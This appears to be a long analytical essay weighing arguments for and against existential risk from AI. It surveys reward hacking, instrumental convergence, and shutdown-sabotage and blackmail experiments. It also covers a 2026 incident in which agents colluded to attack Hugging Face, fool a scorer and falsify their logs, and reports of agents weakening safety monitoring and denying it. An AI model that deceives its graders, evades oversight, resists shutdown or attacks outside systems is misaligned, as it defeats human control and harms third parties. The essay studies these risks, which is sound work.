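GPT-4o's answers show what it understood and would say, but not what it would do if training had rewarded something else. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four environments with hidden loopholes, including one where they could tamper with their own reward and one where they evaluated themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

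The o3 experiment is more direct evidence. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late version understood what the company wanted, since it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. But it then reasoned that it would probably be graded on whether the tests passed, described its plan as "explicit deception", and broke its promise.

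The evidence therefore supports Thorstad's view that a future system is unlikely to fill the world with tumours because it read an instruction too literally. It also supports the reply that a system could still do things it knows people would object to. How often this will happen after good safety training is uncertain, because the worst o3 results come from models that had none, and Jagadeesh and colleagues improved many kinds of behaviour with a small amount of extra training.

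Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the task in a way that fits this evidence. Developers would have to:

1. get a system to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue
2. make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour
3. learn enough about how training generalises to be confident that it will also follow instructions where it could go rogue
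4. give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith thinks the fourth may be comparatively easy, which concedes much of Thorstad's point. The other three are hard because developers can't safely test the case that matters most, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue. If a system behaves well only when it detects signs of being graded, safer tests will mislead developers.

### How wrong the goals would have to be

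Perfect alignment is too high a standard. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An argument for existential risk needs a much larger error, and Thorstad suggests two possible forms. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system cares far too little about whether people lose control of their future. In *rapid swamping*, the system may care a good deal about this, but something else it wants can grow until it outweighs that concern.

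Suppose a system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each unit of its own goal as a gain of 1 point. It would leave people in charge if overriding them gained it only 50 units, but not if it gained 5,000. If the loss should have counted for far more than 1,000 points, the system underweights it.

None of the experiments comes close to showing an error of this size, a point Thorstad makes about the examples of goal misgeneralisation. When a model breaks a promise about a file-editing tool, this shows that its honesty is conditional, but not that it would accept the ruin of humanity for a higher score. Emergent misalignment is more worrying because a small flaw in training had effects well beyond the original task. But researchers observed bad conduct in tests, not a settled goal that the models pursued over months.

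A reward-seeker might also be fairly easy to manage. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares such systems with "classic schemers", whose shared goal would require control of all the world's resources. A reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current task, so one copy has little reason to conspire with another, and developers could satisfy many such systems with few resources. Redwood nevertheless expects vastly superhuman ones to pose an enormous risk of loss of control. The invented scores above show how that could happen without any change in a system's values. The same system leaves people alone for 50 units but overrides them for 5,000 because it is able to gain more.

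## Judging whether such systems would seek power or resist correction

A wrong goal is much more dangerous in a system that also gathers power or stops people from correcting it. The main reason to expect such behaviour is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that survival, resources and other forms of power help with almost any goal, so many agents would seek them. Money, for example, is useful to people with very different aims.

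In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its makers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. He argued that it would also copy itself onto other machines and collect resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces Bostrom's 2012 list of five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's goals is on the list because a system whose goal is to win at chess will win fewer games if somebody retrains it to play the piano, so it has a reason to avoid retraining as well as being switched off.

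Bostrom claims that these things would help many agents, and infers that many agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that the second claim needs its own argument, and that the case for existential risk needs a third, stronger claim.

| Claim | What it means for AI | The same claim about money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help with a wide range of goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
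| Goal pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would seek power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | They would seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would rob a bank, or try to rule the world |

Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. AI systems would pursue goals catastrophically only if they had no such scruples, or scruples too weak to matter. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) takes a middle position, treating instrumental convergence as conditional. It argues that such criticisms don't refute the safety concern but change what evidence is needed to support it.

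### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. A simple example illustrates their theorem. An agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If all four end states are assigned rewards at random in the same way, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best three times in four.

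Counting the cases gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the reward of 10 in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18.

The theorem extends this to much larger problems. Suppose one choice opens up a set of futures that includes a relabelled copy of everything a second choice offers. If the agent can't reach either set any other way, the first choice is best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. This holds however much the agent cares about the distant future.

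Turner and colleagues define power roughly as the best result an agent can still reach, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 0.5. An agent that stays on and can choose among three outcomes has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. They conjecture that agents with long time horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

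### Why random goals are a poor guide

The theorem concerns the share of possible goals that favour staying on. Predicting what a trained system would do also requires knowing which goals training tends to produce.

Thorstad illustrates this with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state in the small case with nine harmless ones, in which the agent counts different kinds of sheep. Nine of the 12 end states are now on the shutdown side, so shutdown is best three times in four. If real agents behaved like this, adding such states would be an easy fix for their designers. If a clever agent would instead see the nine kinds of sheep-counting as much the same thing, the number of end states is a poor guide to what it will prefer, which undermines the original result too.

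Thorstad's other example is a choice between helping an old lady across the road, worth 1 to Thorstad, and robbing her, worth −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most rearrangements of the values favour a crime. Thorstad would still be no more likely to commit one, because those values came from upbringing and moral learning, not from chance.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind partly answered this in 2023. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and showed that the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. However, they made simplifying assumptions about which of those goals the agent ends up with, and their conclusion is weaker if training favours the harmless ones.

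An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense may still be no threat. For example, an agent that wants to save whales gains power in this sense when it gets a boat.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what perfectly rational agents would do if their desires were random. Gallow found three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep their present desires, and to prefer choices that leave more choices later. *The Veto Variable* describes these as biases, not guarantees. Gallow found no comparable bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with. But a bias towards keeping present desires would make a system resist retraining, so Gallow's analysis weakens the argument that such systems would seek conquest more than the argument that they would resist correction.

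### The incentive to keep the switch out of reach

Stuart Russell illustrates the control problem with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so if fetching coffee were its only goal, it would have a reason to disable its off switch, even without a fear of death.

In 2017, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a remedy, which was to build systems that aim to do what people want but are unsure what that is. Suppose an AI agent is considering cancelling a family's holiday because a storm is coming. It thinks there is a 60% chance that cancelling would please them (worth 10) and a 40% chance that it would upset them (worth −10).

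| What the agent does | Expected value to the family |
|---|---|
| Cancels without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits, and lets the family stop it if they object | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the agent learns something from the family's decision. An agent in this position would keep its off switch working.

The remedy weakens if people make mistakes. If the family makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than cancelling only if *e* is below 40%. If the agent is instead 95% sure that cancelling is right, cancelling is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the agent should wait only if the family errs less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes like these, the agent has a reason to accept correction only while people are less likely to be wrong than it is, which is a problem when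 people are building the system to have better judgement than their own.

The system must also aim to satisfy the family's wishes, which brings back the specification problem. An agent that aimed only for a high score would learn nothing useful from the family's objection unless the objection affected its score. Developers can instead train a system to accept correction whether or not it agrees, but they then need to know whether it will still do so when that means failing at a task.

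### Whether AI can want anything

A common objection is that this reasoning treats machines as though they had desires. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, warns that people may be projecting their own outlook as evolved creatures onto systems that nobody has built yet. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, and a language model has no such evolutionary history.

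Gowers once raised a similar objection with Yudkowsky but has since abandoned it. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes Gowers as now putting the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Gowers defines a want as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", not as a felt urge. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the decisive evidence for Gowers. Until recently Gowers had worried more about climate change, and admits to having avoided the subject of extinction partly for fear of the responsibilities that taking it seriously might bring.

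Cheung writes out Gowers's reasoning as a product:

P(AI kills everyone) = P(it has wants) × P(it wants to kill everyone, if it has wants) × P(it can, if it wants to)

Suppose the last two probabilities are 5% and 40%. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of having wants gets a total of 0.2%, and someone who accepts Gowers's definition gets 2%. That is a tenfold increase, but even a chess program meets the definition, so people who agree that AI has wants still have to work out which wants it has.

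Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues argue in *The Problem* (2025) that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented and to pursue the wrong goals. The first claim is easy to believe, since companies are trying to sell agents that keep working until they finish a job. Boudry's warning is still useful against the assumption that AI will value survival for its own sake. Instrumental convergence predicts only that a system will protect itself when doing so helps it achieve another goal.

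### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

In 2025 several groups tested what models would do when shutdown got in the way of a task. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer would shut down before it could finish. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, sabotage still occurred in seven of 100.

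Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were confusing, because they asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that prevented this. When the researchers made it explicit that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. On this reading, o3 had misjudged which instruction mattered more. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions, and some still interfered, in certain set-ups as often as 97% of the time. How often they interfered depended heavily on the wording, including whether it implied that the model's survival was at stake.

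Both sides' results can be explained without a drive to survive. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle to finishing. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because an off switch is useful only if it works even when a system is inclined to continue its task.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the emails of a fictional firm. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

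The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal and placed the compromising emails where it would find them. They reported no case of such blackmail in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this kind of research to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. The ape studies relied too much on striking anecdotes and human interpretations of what the animals did, and Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming AI.

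A model might also blackmail people only because it recognises a fictional plot and plays along. Anthropic checked this by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The difference is evidence against this explanation, though the beliefs a model states may not drive its behaviour. The experiment shows that models can act this way under pressure, but estimating how often they do so in situations nobody has staged requires evidence from ordinary use and from tests designed for other purposes.

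### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI accidentally created such a case in July 2026, when it ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The test's designers had not meant to include impossible targets, but they estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

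Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined around 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. The agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to get around.

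The table lists the main motives that the investigators' software detected in 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared computer systems or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
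| Carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents in the third row fit instrumental convergence well. They sought access that could be useful for many purposes, often with no clear idea how it would help with their own task. The evidence fits self-preservation less well. Some agents volunteered for risky experiments that ended their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One judged its own task nearly hopeless and reasoned, "Sacrifice rational." The conditional version of the thesis would predict this, because an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by stopping.

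Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it judged this to be manipulation. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One dealt with its doubts by reasoning that the task was impossible, that its peers were already taking part in the attack, and that "We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but found none that alerted anyone.

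This is a problem for Thorstad's comparison with the bank. Thorstad expects moral understanding to restrain a capable system, as it restrains most people. Many of these agents understood that they were doing something wrong but did it anyway to get a passing grade.

Agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. They did this to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. But people read the same records, so they could still be misled. The agents also often planned ways around automated security checks that blocked their next step.

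The incident provides little evidence about whether the agents would resist shutdown. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside them ended their runs, and nobody had warned them. When Hugging Face later cut off access, some of the remaining agents took this for a technical fault and waited. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

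Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise traced the cheating to tasks that seemed impossible. People have since disagreed about whether the agents "went rogue". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom cites an article denying it, but regards the incident as the clearest warning yet that AI may be nearing dangerous levels of ability. The agents were trying to pass the test, so they didn't rebel against its aim, but they broke its rules and attacked a company that had no part in setting it.

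### Later incidents and the ladder of claims

Other incidents in 2026 come closer to resisting correction. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had found two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company described the effects as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

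Goal realisation was never seriously in doubt, since access and computing power are plainly useful. The 2026 incidents are good evidence for goal pursuit in some existing agents, particularly persistent ones with a task they can't complete honestly. The behaviour didn't depend on anyone planting a compromising email. But the incidents don't establish goal pursuit for a wide range of intelligent agents, as Thorstad's version requires, because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

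There is still no direct evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit. Most of these agents would have been satisfied with a passing score, and ruling the world would not have helped them get it. To pursue a goal catastrophically, a system would need a goal that is never satisfied, or one that people would prevent it from achieving for as long as they had the power to. It would also have to care too little about people to hold back. The agents' weak scruples make this last condition easier to imagine, but the stakes they faced were so much smaller that nobody can infer how the same agents would behave if achieving their goal meant that humans lost control of the future.

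Carlsmith's fourth premise is that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. The incidents make the first part considerably more believable than it was in 2021, but the second depends far more on how capable the systems are. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control of it, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

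## Judging whether AI could overpower people and whether people could stop it

An AI system that seeks power can disempower humanity only if it becomes strong enough to win and people fail to stop it in time. Speed affects both conditions, because the faster AI improves, the less time people have to find its faults and prepare.

### How an intelligence explosion would work

In Good's intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, a loop researchers now call *recursive self-improvement*. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the loop's behaviour depends most on how long each cycle takes.

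Suppose that AI's ability doubles in 12 months, and that each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and their total approaches 24 months without passing it. Mathematically, ability becomes infinite within two years. If each doubling instead takes 1.3 times as long as the one before, ability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. The table shows how many months it takes to reach a given level.

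| Ability compared with the start | Each doubling takes half as long | Half as long, but never under a month | Every doubling takes 12 months | Each doubling takes 1.3 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 times | 21 | 21 | 36 | 48 |
| 32 times | 23.3 | 23.5 | 60 | 109 |
| 1,024 times | Just under 24 | 28.5 | 120 | 511 |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI ability to become infinite. If a mathematical model predicts infinite ability, it must stop describing reality at some earlier point, probably because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but training a better AI model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round keeps shrinking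 towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

This is only slightly reassuring. In the column with a one-month minimum, ability never becomes infinite, but after the first two years it grows about 4,000-fold a year. Ord finds it plausible that growth would similarly speed up as AI takes over the research, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off.

Rapid self-improvement could be dangerous even if it levelled off early. Ord points out that safety research and government might not speed up as much as AI does. The jump from one model to the next could also become so large that society never learns from the harm done by a moderately powerful system. A single misaligned system that helped build its successors could corrupt all of them.

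### Why progress might slow down instead

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that AI systems have usually improved quickly at first and then with increasing difficulty. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a system can improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence. For example, a system that starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, will never reach 200. Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the problems a system must solve to improve further may get harder faster than the system gets better.

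The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if each AI system can build a slightly better one, repeating the step eventually leads to superintelligence. As Roman Yampolskiy notes, this assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing its successor. Walsh doubts this, because being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Yampolskiy's reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), accepts that the easy improvements come first.

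Thorstad has raised similar objections in earlier work on the intelligence explosion. One is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips also face physical limits, and factories and power stations take years and a lot of money to build. Even without those limits, the slowest part of a process can limit the speed of the whole. For example, a ten-week research project might involve eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take just over two weeks, so it would be only about five times as fast.

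Models that Ord adapts from economics show what has to be true for growth to accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When AI becomes twice as efficient, its makers can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let λ measure how much the extra effort helps, with a value of 1 if none of it is duplicated, and let β measure how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling then takes

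2^(β − λ)

times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, each takes about 0.76 times as long, and growth accelerates. If β is 1.2, each takes about 1.3 times as long, and growth slows. The 12, 6, 3 series requires a λ of 1 and a β of 0, which means that no effort is wasted and ideas never get harder to find. It is therefore an extreme case, but growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.

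Thorstad also observes that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains, such as in chess ratings. Ord replies that whether gains look steady depends on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 points on the usual chess scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Both descriptions are correct, so it is hard to argue from such trends that intelligence will grow slowly or quickly.

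Limits on data, chips or algorithms could stop an intelligence explosion well short of perfect reasoning. But those limits would protect people only if they stopped it before AI could overpower humanity, and none of these objections shows that they would.

### What the measurements show

METR measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would multiply the horizon by about ten, to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

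Even people who follow the trend closely have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's 2026 post, describes a median guess that the record would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. The forecaster soon decided this was too cautious, and models passed 24 hours by November.

However, time horizons are easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but not the recent part, where longer tasks are harder.

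METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Its guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. The November update included some tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord adds that even a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable only on the kinds of task METR sets, and could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

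*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work includes unclear instructions and unfinished plans that benchmarks leave out, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a manager can hand over 27 hours of ordinary work. But OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing, though much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

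### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence about Good's loop comes from inside the AI company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, without payment from Anthropic.

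METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

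That finding bears directly on Thorstad's objection, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers far more than that. Progress comes partly from larger amounts of computing power and partly from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these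 matter equally,

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

so the work has to go four to nine times as fast. Since the easiest ideas go first, Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But under the same model, further acceleration would take far more work. Suppose computing power and better methods each account for half of progress. To double the overall pace of progress, methods must improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2), which takes nine times as much work. To quadruple it, they must improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times as much. AI could do that much work only if its abilities or numbers grew very quickly. The model also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

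Some researchers expect full automation to take longer. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave a median estimate of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. But he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone can therefore think an explosion is unlikely soon and still see a need to prepare for one.

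### Whether intelligence becomes power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave an influential argument against expecting a sudden takeover in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which is likely to take decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. A hospital might similarly take years to adopt an AI system that already beats its doctors in tests, because it has to check that the system is safe, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

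Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People can do far more than their ancestors could because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. AI adds to those tools, so a hostile system would face people who also have AI. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and office work fits this view. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended tasks were unsurprising.

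One reply is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, even if hospitals take longer to adopt it. METR's assessment suggests that this is already speeding up progress. AI could therefore become far more capable while most of the economy is still deciding how to use the previous version. Another reply is that a system acting without permission doesn't need anyone to adopt it. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face's computers without the company's consent. Slow adoption gives people more protection against gradual loss of control, which depends on their handing over decisions, than against a system that breaks in.

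AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would recognise this and try to preserve humanity. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone while it still needed people, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. Rulers can depend on the people they control, as medieval kings depended on peasants for food.

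Rival AI systems could also provide a defence. If several were about equally strong, some could detect and resist an attack by another. But they would have to be independent enough not to fail together. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of the same model, which made it easier for them to cooperate. Ord adds that rapid self-improvement would widen the leader's advantage. If a company is six months ahead, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's when ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when ability doubles every month.

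Intelligence is thus only part of what a takeover would require. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists other conditions for a system acting on its own, including autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating, and safeguards too weak to stop it. It also proposes comparing what AI can do with what people can control:

gap = AI's capabilities − people's capacity to control them

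Nobody has a common scale for AI's power and people's ability to control it, so the formula can't produce a number. It does show that stronger AI is not always more dangerous, because control may improve too. The paper adds that a system needn't surpass people at everything to be hard to control. Large numbers of weaker systems could also be hard to control if they made important decisions.

### How close existing systems are to escaping control

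According to Scribner, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

The report came out in February 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. The report's conclusion was about earlier models, so it isn't enough to determine whether these are safe.

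A later judgement covers only one company and one kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold can't give people time to act if the company doesn't realise that a model has crossed it.

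### Whether people would step in

Many sceptics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but expect people to stop it first. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the *Checkpoints for Intervention* argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
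3. People can therefore prevent the threat by making good decisions along the way.

The table gives the five checkpoints, with the reason for hope and Swoboda and colleagues' reply.

| Checkpoint | Why people might stop the danger there | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence | People can decide not to | They may not recognise the danger in time or agree to stop |
| Supplying it with resources | It needs people to provide energy and chips | It might obtain them without people's help |
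| Automating the whole economy | This is a long way off and would happen in stages | It could use the economy that already exists |
| Giving it access to weapons of mass destruction | Governments can refuse | It might not need their permission |
| Switching it off | People would notice the threat and act | It would expect this and prepare |

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer, "don't build one", applies at the first checkpoint. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put his hope in the last checkpoint when he asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

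People don't always notice quickly when an AI misbehaves. Fortune reported in October 2026 that one of Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July, and that this went undetected and unreported for two months. The harm was trivial, but two months would be a long time in an intelligence explosion, when AI capabilities would be advancing very quickly.

Swoboda and colleagues think the four checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence offer little hope, because such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. This argument is convincing for a system that is already vastly superior, but it leaves out the middle range of power that Barnett and colleagues describe, in which systems could alarm people but not yet overpower them. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal tests, which shows that a company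 can respond to a warning at this stage.

Swoboda and colleagues think deciding not to build a superintelligence is more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they build it and to persuade every competitor to hold back. New abilities can appear without warning, and developers still understand little of how their models work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and no leading lab joined. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies are unlikely to act responsibly later, when more money is at stake. Their fear is reasonable, but the evidence of danger was much weaker in 2023. Carlsmith suggests that a serious accident might change companies' or governments' minds.

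The argument's main flaw is that people may not act when they have the opportunity. A company that ignores one warning because its rivals are close behind has the same reason to ignore the next, so five checkpoints may offer little more protection than one. The checkpoints are useful only if people decide in advance what evidence would make them stop, and give someone the authority to enforce that decision.

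### Whether the real danger is human weakness

Other critics think the trouble will come from careless, foolish or malicious people long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for example, blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this the *Argument from Human Frailty* and set it out as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
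2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing that frailty.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Frailty here includes limited knowledge as well as vices such as recklessness. A developer might train a system on poor data, a user might trust it too much, and a regulator might favour the companies it is supposed to control. These failings can cause harm with today's AI, and measures against them would often help with more advanced systems too. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began with a test that included many impossible tasks by mistake.

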